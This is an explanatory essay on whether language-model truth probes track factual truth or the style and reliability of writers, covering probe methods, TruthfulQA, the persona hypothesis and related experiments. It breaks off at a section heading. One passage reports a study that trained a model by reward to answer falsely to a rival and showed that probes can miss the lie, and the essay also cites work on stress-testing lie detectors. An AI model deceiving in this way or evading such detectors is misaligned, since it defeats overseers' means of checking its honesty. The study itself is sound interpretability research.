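# Do language models' truth representations track falsehood or the style of unreliable writers?

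## Truth probes, and how writing style could mislead them

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. Language models often write fluent text that is wrong, and a reliable probe would help people catch the errors. Probes do well on many collections of true and false statements, but it is less clear what they detect. Models learn from text that people wrote, where truth may well go together with other things, such as sober wording or a careful author. A probe could then score well by detecting the wording or the author.

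A true sentence can be written like a tabloid headline ("FREAKY! Octopus has THREE hearts, boffins reveal!!!"), and a false one can be written like an encyclopedia entry ("The octopus possesses a single heart, which supplies both the gills and the rest of the body"). A probe that tracks truth should score the headline higher, while a probe that tracks style, or how trustworthy the writer seems, should score the encyclopedic sentence higher. If most true sentences in a test set are also the sober ones, the two probes will give nearly the same answers, and their accuracy will not distinguish them.

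### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Probe builders often use the activation at a statement's last token because that position gathers information about the whole sentence, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*.

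A linear probe turns an activation x into a single number:

score = w·x + b

Here w holds one weight for each entry of x, w·x is the sum of each entry times its weight, and b shifts the cutoff. The probe classifies an input as "true" if its score is positive. The truth direction is the direction of w in activation space, along which the score rises fastest.

Liu and colleagues find w in two common ways. Logistic regression converts the score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), and adjusts the weights until those probabilities match the true and false labels of the training statements as closely as possible. The other method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Both methods use only the labels to separate true statements from false ones, so a different feature that lines up with the labels in the training data, which statisticians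 call a confound, can fit them as well as truth does.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe almost always scores false items above true ones, so it picks up a signal closely related to truth but with the sign reversed.

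Researchers also use these directions to change what a model writes, by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. This is called steering. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that reduced a model's factual errors by shifting its activations along a truth direction. If that direction mixes truth with style, steering along it changes both.

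### TruthfulQA

Much of this research trains or tests on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that attract common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies, to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so one that holds only within astrology counts as false. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing.

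In 2021, the best model answered 58% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. But in a January 2025 post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's makers reported that the strongest model they tested scored close to a human baseline and that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models. They also replaced the multiple-choice format, which let a model improve its score by picking the odd one out, with pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, kept similar in length and format where possible.

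### False statements, lies, rough prose and unreliable writers

Discussions of truth and style tend to blur false statements with lies. A statement is false if it fails to match the world, whatever the speaker thinks, while a lie is a deliberate attempt to mislead. Masip and colleagues (2004) found that most researchers' definitions of deception include the intention to mislead and the sender's belief that the information is false, and that only a few mention objective falsity. A car seller who thinks the brakes are faulty but says they work is lying, even if a mechanic fixed them that morning. Someone who repeats in good faith the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is saying something false but isn't lying.

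The word "belief" is ambiguous when applied to language models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definition that an AI lies when "it states something it believes to be false", which leaves open whose belief counts when the model plays a character. The paper uses the default assistant's belief, defined as whatever the assistant answers consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

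An unreliable writer, meaning a source that is often wrong, may still write very well, and low-quality text, with bad spelling or clumsy sentences, can be entirely accurate. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) compared polish with accuracy by rebuilding the filter that OpenAI had used to choose web pages for training GPT-3, a classifier that scores how closely a page resembles books, Wikipedia and selected web pages rather than a random crawl of the web. The researchers ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference in the scores (p = 0.085). Yet the filter gave lower scores to school newspapers from rural areas than to those from cities, even after controlling for home values and parental education. This kind of filter responds to register and topic, so the unreliable outlets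 may still differ from the reliable ones in ways it misses.

That news comparison is between two groups of writers, whereas studies of lying usually examine how a person's language changes when they stop being honest. Results of one kind don't apply to the other. For example, people might become vaguer when they lie, while a sincere crank might be very specific. TruthfulQA's falsehoods are mostly things that people repeat because they believe them. If a model has learned a style that goes with those falsehoods, it is more likely the style of people who hold misconceptions than of people who are lying.

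Surface style also differs from writer reliability. It consists of the features of wording that can change while the claim stays the same, such as register, punctuation, hedging and emotional tone. A model could infer a writer's reliability from these features, but it could also infer it from a newspaper's name or from three absurd claims earlier in the same article. If someone rewrites the octopus headline in sober prose but leaves it under the tabloid's name, a strong hint about the source remains. A probe whose scores don't change after the rewrite may therefore still be responding to the source. Schouten and colleagues relay a related worry from critics of probing, that a probe may detect how commonly people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would believe.

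### A toy case

A model with only two numbers in its activations shows how a probe can go wrong without any error in its training. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for encyclopedic style and −1 for tabloid style. The activation is x = (t, 2s), so style has twice the scale of truth. In the training data t and s always agree, so every true statement is at (1, 2) and every false one is at (−1, −2).

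Many choices of weights separate these two points perfectly. The table compares three that each give the true training statements a score of exactly +1 and the false ones −1.

| Weights | Score | Squared length of the weights | True tabloid headline | False encyclopedic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), truth only | t | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| (0, 1/2), style only | s | 1/4 | −1 | +1 |
| (1/5, 2/5), both | (t + 4s)/5 | 1/5 | −3/5 | +3/5 |

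Both ways of building a probe give the bottom row, up to a constant factor. The difference of class means is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which points the same way as (1, 2). In logistic regression, each training statement moves the weights in the direction of its label times its activation. That product is (1, 2) for both true and false statements, so weights that start at zero stay on the line through (1, 2). This is an instance of a general theorem that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on logistic regression converges, from any starting point, to the direction of the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

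Up to a constant factor, the weights are (1, 2), which gives a score of 1·t + 2·2s = t + 4s. In training, the probe scores +5 on every true statement and −5 on every false one, for an AUROC of 1. The octopus headline gets 1 − 4 = −3, and the false encyclopedic sentence gets −1 + 4 = +3. Whenever truth and style disagree, the score takes the sign of style, so the AUROC is 0 on a test set made up only of such cases. More data like the training set would never reveal this fault, because the truth-only weights also have an AUROC of 1 there. High accuracy on ordinary data therefore cannot establish what a probe tracks, and a crossed test is needed, in which truth and style vary independently or are opposed.

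Whether the probe follows truth or style depends on their relative scale. If style has scale k instead of 2, the score becomes t + k²s, because k multiplies both the activation and the weight. When k is below 1, the probe follows truth even though truth and style always matched in its training data. Rescaling both coordinates to the same spread before fitting, a common precaution, would give them equal influence here. It probably helps less in a real network, where a feature can also gain influence by occupying many coordinates.

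There is some reason to expect style to account for more of the variation in a model's activations than truth does. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two facts about a string of bits. The easy one was the value of a single bit, and the harder one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. It still accounted for more when the networks learned the hard feature first, but the gap was smaller. Punctuation and register are presumably easier to compute than factual accuracy. But applying the result to them means extrapolating from small networks and artificial features, and Lampinen and colleagues note that architecture, training method and task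 can shift or even reverse the bias.

A single counterexample can also make the toy probe follow truth instead of style. If the training set includes the octopus headline, correctly labelled, the weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy both w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0), which uses truth alone. One counterexample is enough only in the limit of long training, and Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent approaches that limit very slowly. The difference of class means needs far more counterexamples. If a fraction e of the statements in each class breaks the pattern, its score is t + 4(1 − 2e)s, so it follows style until e exceeds three eighths.

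*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in synthetic data where neither of two features predicted the label perfectly and the two often disagreed. Linear models relied on the large-scale feature little more than they should have, while networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on it too much. So a linear probe is most likely to be misled when its training data contain few or no examples where the two features disagree.

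### The same ambiguity in real models

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) prompted a model with a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer always agree, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either one, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by reward until it answered falsely on every rival trial. The ally-trained probe then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the comparison shows that the truth was still recoverable but not how much each change in the training contributed. In the same study, two probes on Llama-3.1-8B were both 100% accurate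 on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

Jayabahu's confound is the prescribed answer. The nearest counterpart for style comes from TruthfulQA. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer in the 2025 paired version of TruthfulQA by six features of its wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length and the variety of its vocabulary. A logistic regression on these features, with no access to the questions, told correct from incorrect answers 68.9% of the time. Most of its predictive power came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

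Namjoo and colleagues then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using TruthfulQA answers, and tested them on 131 new answer pairs with the cues reversed. In these pairs, the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length, and the true answer was a bare assertion. Five of the nine classifiers fell below chance. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs, compared with 63.4% on pairs with natural wording. The other four scored between 58.8% and 63.4% on the reversed pairs, so the cues misled only some of the classifiers. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is an awkward case. "No" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, so it is partly content and partly style.

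*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers mainly capture whether a sentence affirms or negates something, and that a direction for truth emerges only in deeper layers.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA do badly on other datasets, as we would expect if they rely on its quirks. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA that was right on 82.3% of held-out items but on only 54.4%, barely above chance, across eight other datasets. Those datasets also differed in topic and task format, so style can't explain the whole drop. When they trained on more than 40 datasets instead, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task rose to about 70%, and the variety of the datasets mattered more than the number of examples. We would expect this from the toy case, since a confound that holds in one dataset often fails in another.

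## The view that models recognise reliable writers

Nobody labels a language model's training text as true or false, so it isn't obvious why the model's activations should separate true statements from false ones. One explanation is that models learn to recognise reliable writers, because knowing what sort of person is writing helps predict how a text continues. For example, someone who has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most people to claim that the earth is flat. If a model keeps track of writers in this way, its activations will differ between reliable and unreliable writers, and a truth probe could pick up that difference.

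### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

The idea goes back to *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which illustrated it with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions (A), a third believe a different set (B), and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, with no name attached and no prose style. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on 10,000 such articles. A linear classifier then identified the type of author in 98% of new articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

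That score is probably close to the best possible. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will draw five propositions in a row from the same set one time in 16. Those articles look exactly like the work of an A or B author, and getting them wrong lowers the score by 1/3 × 1/16, or about 2 percentage points.

The network's state also controlled what it wrote. When Andreas set the starting state to its average over A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

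Andreas cited an experiment from the TruthfulQA paper as evidence from larger models. About 38% of a model's answers were truthful after an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after one full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts covered the facts in the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, so it worked partly as an instruction, and the model's representation of the writer can't explain the whole gain.

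### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, used this idea to explain truth probes. Different writers may be reliable on different subjects, such as a health agency on vaccines and a newspaper on elections, so a model needs something that connects these writers if it is to have one truth direction that works across subjects. They propose that reliable writers share features, such as a formal tone and agreement on certain facts, and that the model groups these writers into a "truthful persona".

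Joshi and colleagues hypothesise that a model infers from the context whether the writer belongs to the truthful group, represents this in its activations, and continues the text accordingly. They also hypothesise that it can do this only if truthful writers in the training data share features. They restrict the hypothesis to falsehoods that people repeat online, and leave out errors that a model invents.

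Training might produce such a representation because a model that infers how reliable a writer is predicts text better than one that treats each claim separately. Suppose that half of the writers on disputed subjects are reliable and get 90% of their claims right, while the other half get 30% right. The first claim from an unknown writer then has a 60% chance of being right. A reliable writer makes a false claim 10% of the time and an unreliable one 70% of the time, so a single false claim, on any subject, moves the odds that the writer is reliable from 1:1 to 1:7. The chance that the writer's next claim is right drops to 37.5%.

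Style can enter the calculation in the same way. If 80% of reliable writers and 40% of unreliable ones write formally, a formal tone doubles the odds that the writer is reliable. After one false claim, the odds that a formal writer is reliable are 2:7, and the next claim has a 43% chance of being right. Accuracy and style are both evidence of the writer's reliability, so a probe that reads reliability will respond to both. How much it responds to each depends on how informative each was in the training text.

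The persona hypothesis doesn't by itself imply that truth probes detect style. Joshi and colleagues take no position on which features the truthful group shares, and they acknowledge that, without knowing whether those features are spurious, it is hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what is truthful.

### Predicting the answer's truthfulness from the question

If a model infers a persona from context, its activations should reflect that persona before it answers. To test this, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from Stanford, and recorded its activations before it wrote anything. They used another model to label Alpaca's answers as truthful or untruthful, trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations on half of the questions, and tested the probes on the other half.

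The best probe, at layer 17, reached a weighted F1 of about 65%. F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each class, and weighted F1 averages those scores in proportion to class size. Probes on the instruction, which was the same for every question, did no better than guessing. Scores rose as the model processed more of the question.

The signal is real but modest. In a later test, Alpaca answered 39% of questions truthfully. At that rate, a probe that always predicted "untruthful" would have a weighted F1 of about 46% and would be right 61% of the time. The best probes were right about 70% of the time.

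Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects either the question's style or a false assumption in it. One of their examples, "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?", contains a false assumption but is neutrally worded. A model that reacts to that question is reacting to its content, so even if they are right about the persona, the result does not show what role style plays.

The probe might also track a model's confidence rather than anything about writers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar experiment with plain trivia on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted which questions a model would get right about the locations of cities, the birth years of notable people and Olympic medals. It's hard to see what sort of writer a model could infer from "In which country is the city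 of Hungerford located?" Models sometimes replied "I don't know" without being told that they could, and these replies correlated strongly with the probe's score, which suggests that the probe tracks confidence. However, it failed on mathematical word problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) adds that linear probes on activations from before the answer can also predict how difficult people find a question.

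Joshi and colleagues checked whether Alpaca was just better at some topics than others. Their probe beat random guessing within five of the six largest TruthfulQA categories, so topic can't be the whole explanation. But questions within a topic also differ in difficulty. If the persona reading is right, the score should change when someone asks the same question in a different voice, and they didn't test this.

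### Fine-tuning on true and false answers

Joshi and colleagues' second experiment tested whether truthfulness carries over from one subject to another. They fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of TruthfulQA's questions, paired with either true or false answers, and tested it on the other 20%. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality shouldn't teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. If training on the first question improves the model's answer to the second, it must have learned something more general.

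The table gives the percentage of truthful answers after each kind of fine-tuning, with 95% confidence intervals. TriviaQA and MS MARCO are question-answering datasets used as controls, to show how much the model gains from practice at answering questions. The last row covers 83 questions about misconceptions, taken from BIG-bench, a separate collection of tests for language models.

| Test | No fine-tuning | True answers | False answers | TriviaQA | MS MARCO |
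|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, automatic grading | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 37.8 ± 7.4 |
| TruthfulQA, human grading | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 |
| BIG-bench, human grading | 54.2 ± 10.7 | 59.4 ± 10.5 | 30.7 ± 9.9 | 45.3 ± 10.7 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

Fine-tuning had large effects on TruthfulQA in both directions, and neither control came close to the gain from true answers. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of questions that the researchers had held out of training. Training on 20% of the questions, or about 160, worked as well as training on 80%. Joshi and colleagues argue that we should expect this if fine-tuning selects a persona that the model already has, instead of teaching it new facts.

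A cruder explanation also fits these results. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could learn from a few examples to contradict the question, which would help it in every category. The controls can't rule this out, because they don't particularly reward contradiction.

The BIG-bench row is therefore the most informative. Training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, from 54.2% to 59.4%, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Training on false answers lowered it by more than 23 points, to 30.7%, with no overlap between the intervals. So outside TruthfulQA there is good evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions, but little that truthfulness does. Even the drop has a less interesting explanation, since the model might have learned to agree with whatever misconception appears in a question.

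### The arithmetic laboratory

The second part of the hypothesis concerns training data, which researchers can't easily control in a large model. Joshi and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on equations written by artificial "agents". Each equation has the form a | x op y = z, where the token a names the agent. Each operator has a true reading and a false one. If these are addition and subtraction, for instance, 3 op 2 is 5 on the true reading and 1 on the false one. An agent uses the true reading at least 80% of the time on operators where it is truthful, and at most 20% of the time on operators where it is untruthful.

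One experiment used four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. Some models learned from data with a truthful cluster, in which two agents were truthful on every operator and two were untruthful on every operator. Others learned from data in which each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so that no agent was reliable overall. The researchers trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better on models whose training data had a truthful cluster, whatever the number of operators.

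Another experiment tested whether models apply an agent's record of truthfulness to an operator they have never seen paired with that agent. Agents A, B and C appeared with all four operators, while D to G appeared with only the first three. The table shows the operators on which A, B, C and G were truthful (T) or untruthful (U).

| Operator | A, B, C with a truthful cluster | A, B, C without one | G in both runs |
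|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, T, U | T, U, U | T |
| 2 | T, T, U | T, U, T | T |
| 3 | T, T, U | U, T, U | T |
| 4 | T, T, U | U, T, T | not shown |

With a truthful cluster, the model gave true answers for G on operator 4 and false answers for D, which was untruthful on operators 1 to 3. Without the cluster, it gave false answers for G, even though G had been truthful on every operator the model had seen it use. Joshi and colleagues explain that without the cluster, G most resembles A, which matches G on operators 1 and 2 but is untruthful on operator 4.

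In both runs, the model treats an agent like the other agents it most resembles, much as a film service predicts someone's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Truth plays no special part in this, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" throughout would not change any equation in the training data.

The model also cannot rely on surface style, since the equations contain no prose and the agent's name is given. The experiment therefore shows that a shared record of accuracy is enough for a model to group sources, but not whether models use style to group them in real text. Andreas's encyclopedia is closer to real text in that the network had to infer the author from the content, though it also had no stylistic cues.

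Joshi and colleagues also probed the model's last layer and could recover both the true and the false answer to the held-out operator. For the untruthful agent D, a probe recovered the true answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for an unrelated control answer. For the truthful agent G, a probe recovered the false answer 79.3% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the control. So the model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent. If large models do the same, the correct answer may remain in their activations while they imitate an unreliable writer. However, these probes recover the answers themselves, and a truth probe would also have to identify which one is true.

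### Does style mark a reliable source?

Joshi and colleagues cite *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin, 2023) as evidence that wording alone can reveal a false answer. Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin measured 220 linguistic features of GPT-3's answers, such as the variety of adjectives and the number of named entities per word, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier correctly labelled 75.6% of the largest model's TruthfulQA answers. But 642 of that model's 836 answers were untruthful, so always guessing "untruthful" would have been right 76.8% of the time. For the smallest model, the classifier and the constant guess were both right 69.1% of the time.

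The classifiers did far worse when Lee and colleagues trained them on TruthfulQA and tested them on elementary science questions, or the reverse. Accuracy was 26.1% in one direction and 23.5% in the other. The lower figure is almost exactly the share of truthful answers in TruthfulQA, so a classifier could score about that much there by calling every answer truthful. Lee and colleagues report that their classifiers often favoured a single label, and attribute this to the small amount of data. The study gives almost no support to the idea that false answers have a recognisable style.

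There is better evidence that style affects what models learn. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving one version of the facts in one style and a conflicting version in another. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on both versions, then checked which one it gave the higher probability. It gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 60.7% of comparisons with the social-media version and 63.9% of comparisons with the novelistic version. A well-spelled version got the higher probability in 59.5% of comparisons with a misspelled one. Because the people were fictional, the model could not have learned earlier which version was right. The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test sentences were in a novelistic style, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the test. But this preference varied with the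 type of fact, at 80.1% for birth dates and only 55.0% for employers.

Li and colleagues suspect that models prefer certain styles because text in those styles tends to agree with the rest of the training data. They tested this with invented newspaper names. When one group of newspapers matched most of the other text about some people, the model came to prefer that group's claims about other people too. This is very close to the persona hypothesis, except that the model's preference depends on agreement with the majority, which is a good guide to truth only where the majority is right.

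Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, got a similar effect from meaningless markers. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a model on questions about them, along with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". One random string marked definitions that fitted the questions, and another marked definitions that contradicted them. They then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two markers, but no questions about them. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable marker.

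In a variant where the markers were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable marker than on correct definitions with the unreliable one. A sober style might cause the same kind of error in ordinary text.

However, the main effect was small, and the researchers couldn't fully explain it. In one test, definitions with a brand-new marker did better than definitions with the reliable marker. In the standard version of the experiment, linear probes also couldn't recover from the model's activations which marker had introduced an alias. A sign of reliability can apparently change what a model learns without leaving a direction that a probe could find when the model answers. Li and colleagues' result is limited as evidence about truth probes for the same reason, since a preference during training needn't show up as a truth direction.

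When a prompt names the source, models use that information rather poorly. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one. When Reuters was the reliable source, the unreliable one still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models change their answers after reading a claim from a named source. The size of the change correlated at 0.07 with the source's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. When models first rated each source, the correlation with their own ratings was 0.46, so inaccurate ratings account for much of the problem. If a probe reads a model's estimate of who is reliable, it will reproduce those mistakes.

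### A truth signal without style

A model can also develop a truth direction when its training text contains no stylistic cues. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on pairs of facts, each made of a subject and an attribute, such as "the capital of France" and "Paris". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that detects that the first fact is wrong can therefore assign less probability to the correct attribute in the second.

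With a very large number of possible attributes, noticing this improves the prediction of the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on average. That is a full bit when half of the pairs are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The small gain was still enough. With 99% correct pairs, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and a linear separation between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

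The model separates true from false statements by comparing what it has stored about the subject with the attribute it has just read. Its attention layer adds the two together. If they match, they largely cancel, and the resulting vector is shorter. Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which makes the prediction of the next attribute sharper after a true statement than after a false one. True and false statements become linearly separable only after this step.

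This is a version of the persona account in which the model uses one claim, rather than the writer's style, to predict how reliable the next will be. Comparing each claim with what the model has memorised helps with that prediction, so the resulting direction does depend on content. "True" here means matching what the model has seen most often, so a misconception that is more common than the correct answer would count as true.

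For this to happen in ordinary training, false statements have to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this clustering in news articles whose events were labelled by whether they took place. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels generally record what an article presents as not having happened, as in "the minister did not resign". An accurate article can contain many such events, so the figure is weak evidence that false claims cluster.

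Their test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. The model gave the correct answer to a simple factual prompt about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. The sentences all came from one set of plain statements about which languages people speak, so style can't explain the difference. But the model might have been copying a pattern of wrong answers from the preceding sentences, without inferring anything about a writer.

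Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that models can learn an abstract truth direction that doesn't depend on vocabulary, although it emerges slowly. Their training data contained no stylistic shortcut, so the experiments can't show which signal a model would rely on if it had both. Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features take up more of a network's activations, which is a reason to expect style to have an advantage.

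Even when true and false statements share the same style, a model may not favour the true ones if the false ones follow a consistent rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced those frequencies would split its probability equally between correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave them 49%, and models of up to 3 billion parameters showed no clear preference either. With one false rule of a different design, however, the correct solutions got 56%.

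Krestnikov earlier argued that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but withdrew the claim after further experiments failed to support it. The remaining result suggests that models can discount random mistakes more easily than a false system with its own rules. A community that shares a detailed conspiracy theory may therefore form as clear a persona as a community of experts.

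## The view that models represent truth itself

Truth probes may work because the model keeps track of whether each statement is true, whoever wrote it, which is a simpler explanation than personas. The best argument for this view uses sentences that differ in truth but not in style. "The city of Bhopal is in India" is true and "The city of Bhopal is in Peru" is false, but both have the same register, punctuation and degree of confidence. If a probe separates the true sentences from the false ones across many such examples, it can't be using style and must draw on something the model has stored about cities and countries.

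The difference of class means shows why matched wording helps. Suppose that a statement's activation is a fixed part plus t·u plus s·v. Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, s measures its style, and u and v are the directions in which the model represents truth and style. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives

2u + (average s of true statements − average s of false statements)·v

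If true statements tend to be more formal, the v term tilts the probe toward style, as in the toy case. Using one template for every sentence removes the v term and leaves only the truth direction u. It also removes the effect of any other feature the template keeps constant, but not of features that still vary with truth. For example, "Bhopal" and "India" often occur together, so a probe could be detecting that association instead of truth.

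### True and false sentences from one template

Marks and Tegmark (2024) used sentences of this kind for the experiments in *The Geometry of Truth*. Each set of simple, uncontroversial statements followed its own template: 1,496 were about the locations of cities, 354 were about the meanings of Spanish words, and 1,980 each had the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". They also negated the city and Spanish statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

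Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model might store a statement's truth value by using patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. One prompt included the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and the other included the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the model toward the label "TRUE". Copies had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They trained their probes on activations from the end of the statement.

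They then plotted these activations along the directions in which the activations varied most, without using the labels. In Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements from the simple sets formed separate groups. In the smaller model, the main direction for the city statements also separated true from false in other sets, including messier ones that other researchers had collected. Truth stands out in the simple sets partly because little else varies, so the plots don't show that it would outweigh style in ordinary text.

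The results depended on model size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" sentences. Both sets separated in the same direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features, so a probe that finds only a surface feature in a small model might find something closer to truth in a large one.

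A probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements about cities and their negations could also classify statements on other topics and in forms absent from its training data. A quirk of the city template would not easily explain this.

Probability is a more serious alternative explanation, since a model predicts text and true sentences are often more likely. Marks and Tegmark built a control set of 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this set couldn't reliably tell true statements from false ones. Negated sentences also help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth correlated with probability at 0.85 for the city statements but at −0.63 for their negations, so a probe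 that tracked probability would misclassify many of the negations.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe might detect a feature that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by steering LLaMA-13B. They gave the model several statements about Spanish words, each labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by one without a label. They then added a truth direction to the activations at the end of the last statement and recorded the probability of each label.

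The table shows the size of the effect for directions calculated as differences of class means. A value of 0 means no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labelled the shifted statements as confidently as it labelled statements that really had the opposite truth value.

| Text used to find the direction | False statements, shifted toward true | True statements, shifted toward false |
|---|---|---|
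| City statements | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The most effective direction came from sentences about geography, but it also changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish vocabulary. It moved the average verdict on true statements from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92% probability.

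The last row is hard to explain on the truth view. The control text contains no true or false claims, yet its direction had well over half the effect of a truth direction when it shifted false statements toward true. Marks and Tegmark emphasise that the effect is smaller, which suggests that the model represents more than probability. The comparison between the first two rows supports them better. Adding negations breaks the link between truth and probability, and made the direction more effective. If the model's verdicts depended only on probability, the direction should have become less effective.

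Logistic regression usually found directions with weaker effects. With the city statements and their negations, for example, the value for false statements was 0.66 instead of 0.95. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its direction away from the truth feature to avoid overlap with other features, which can improve classification.

### Why earlier probes failed on negation

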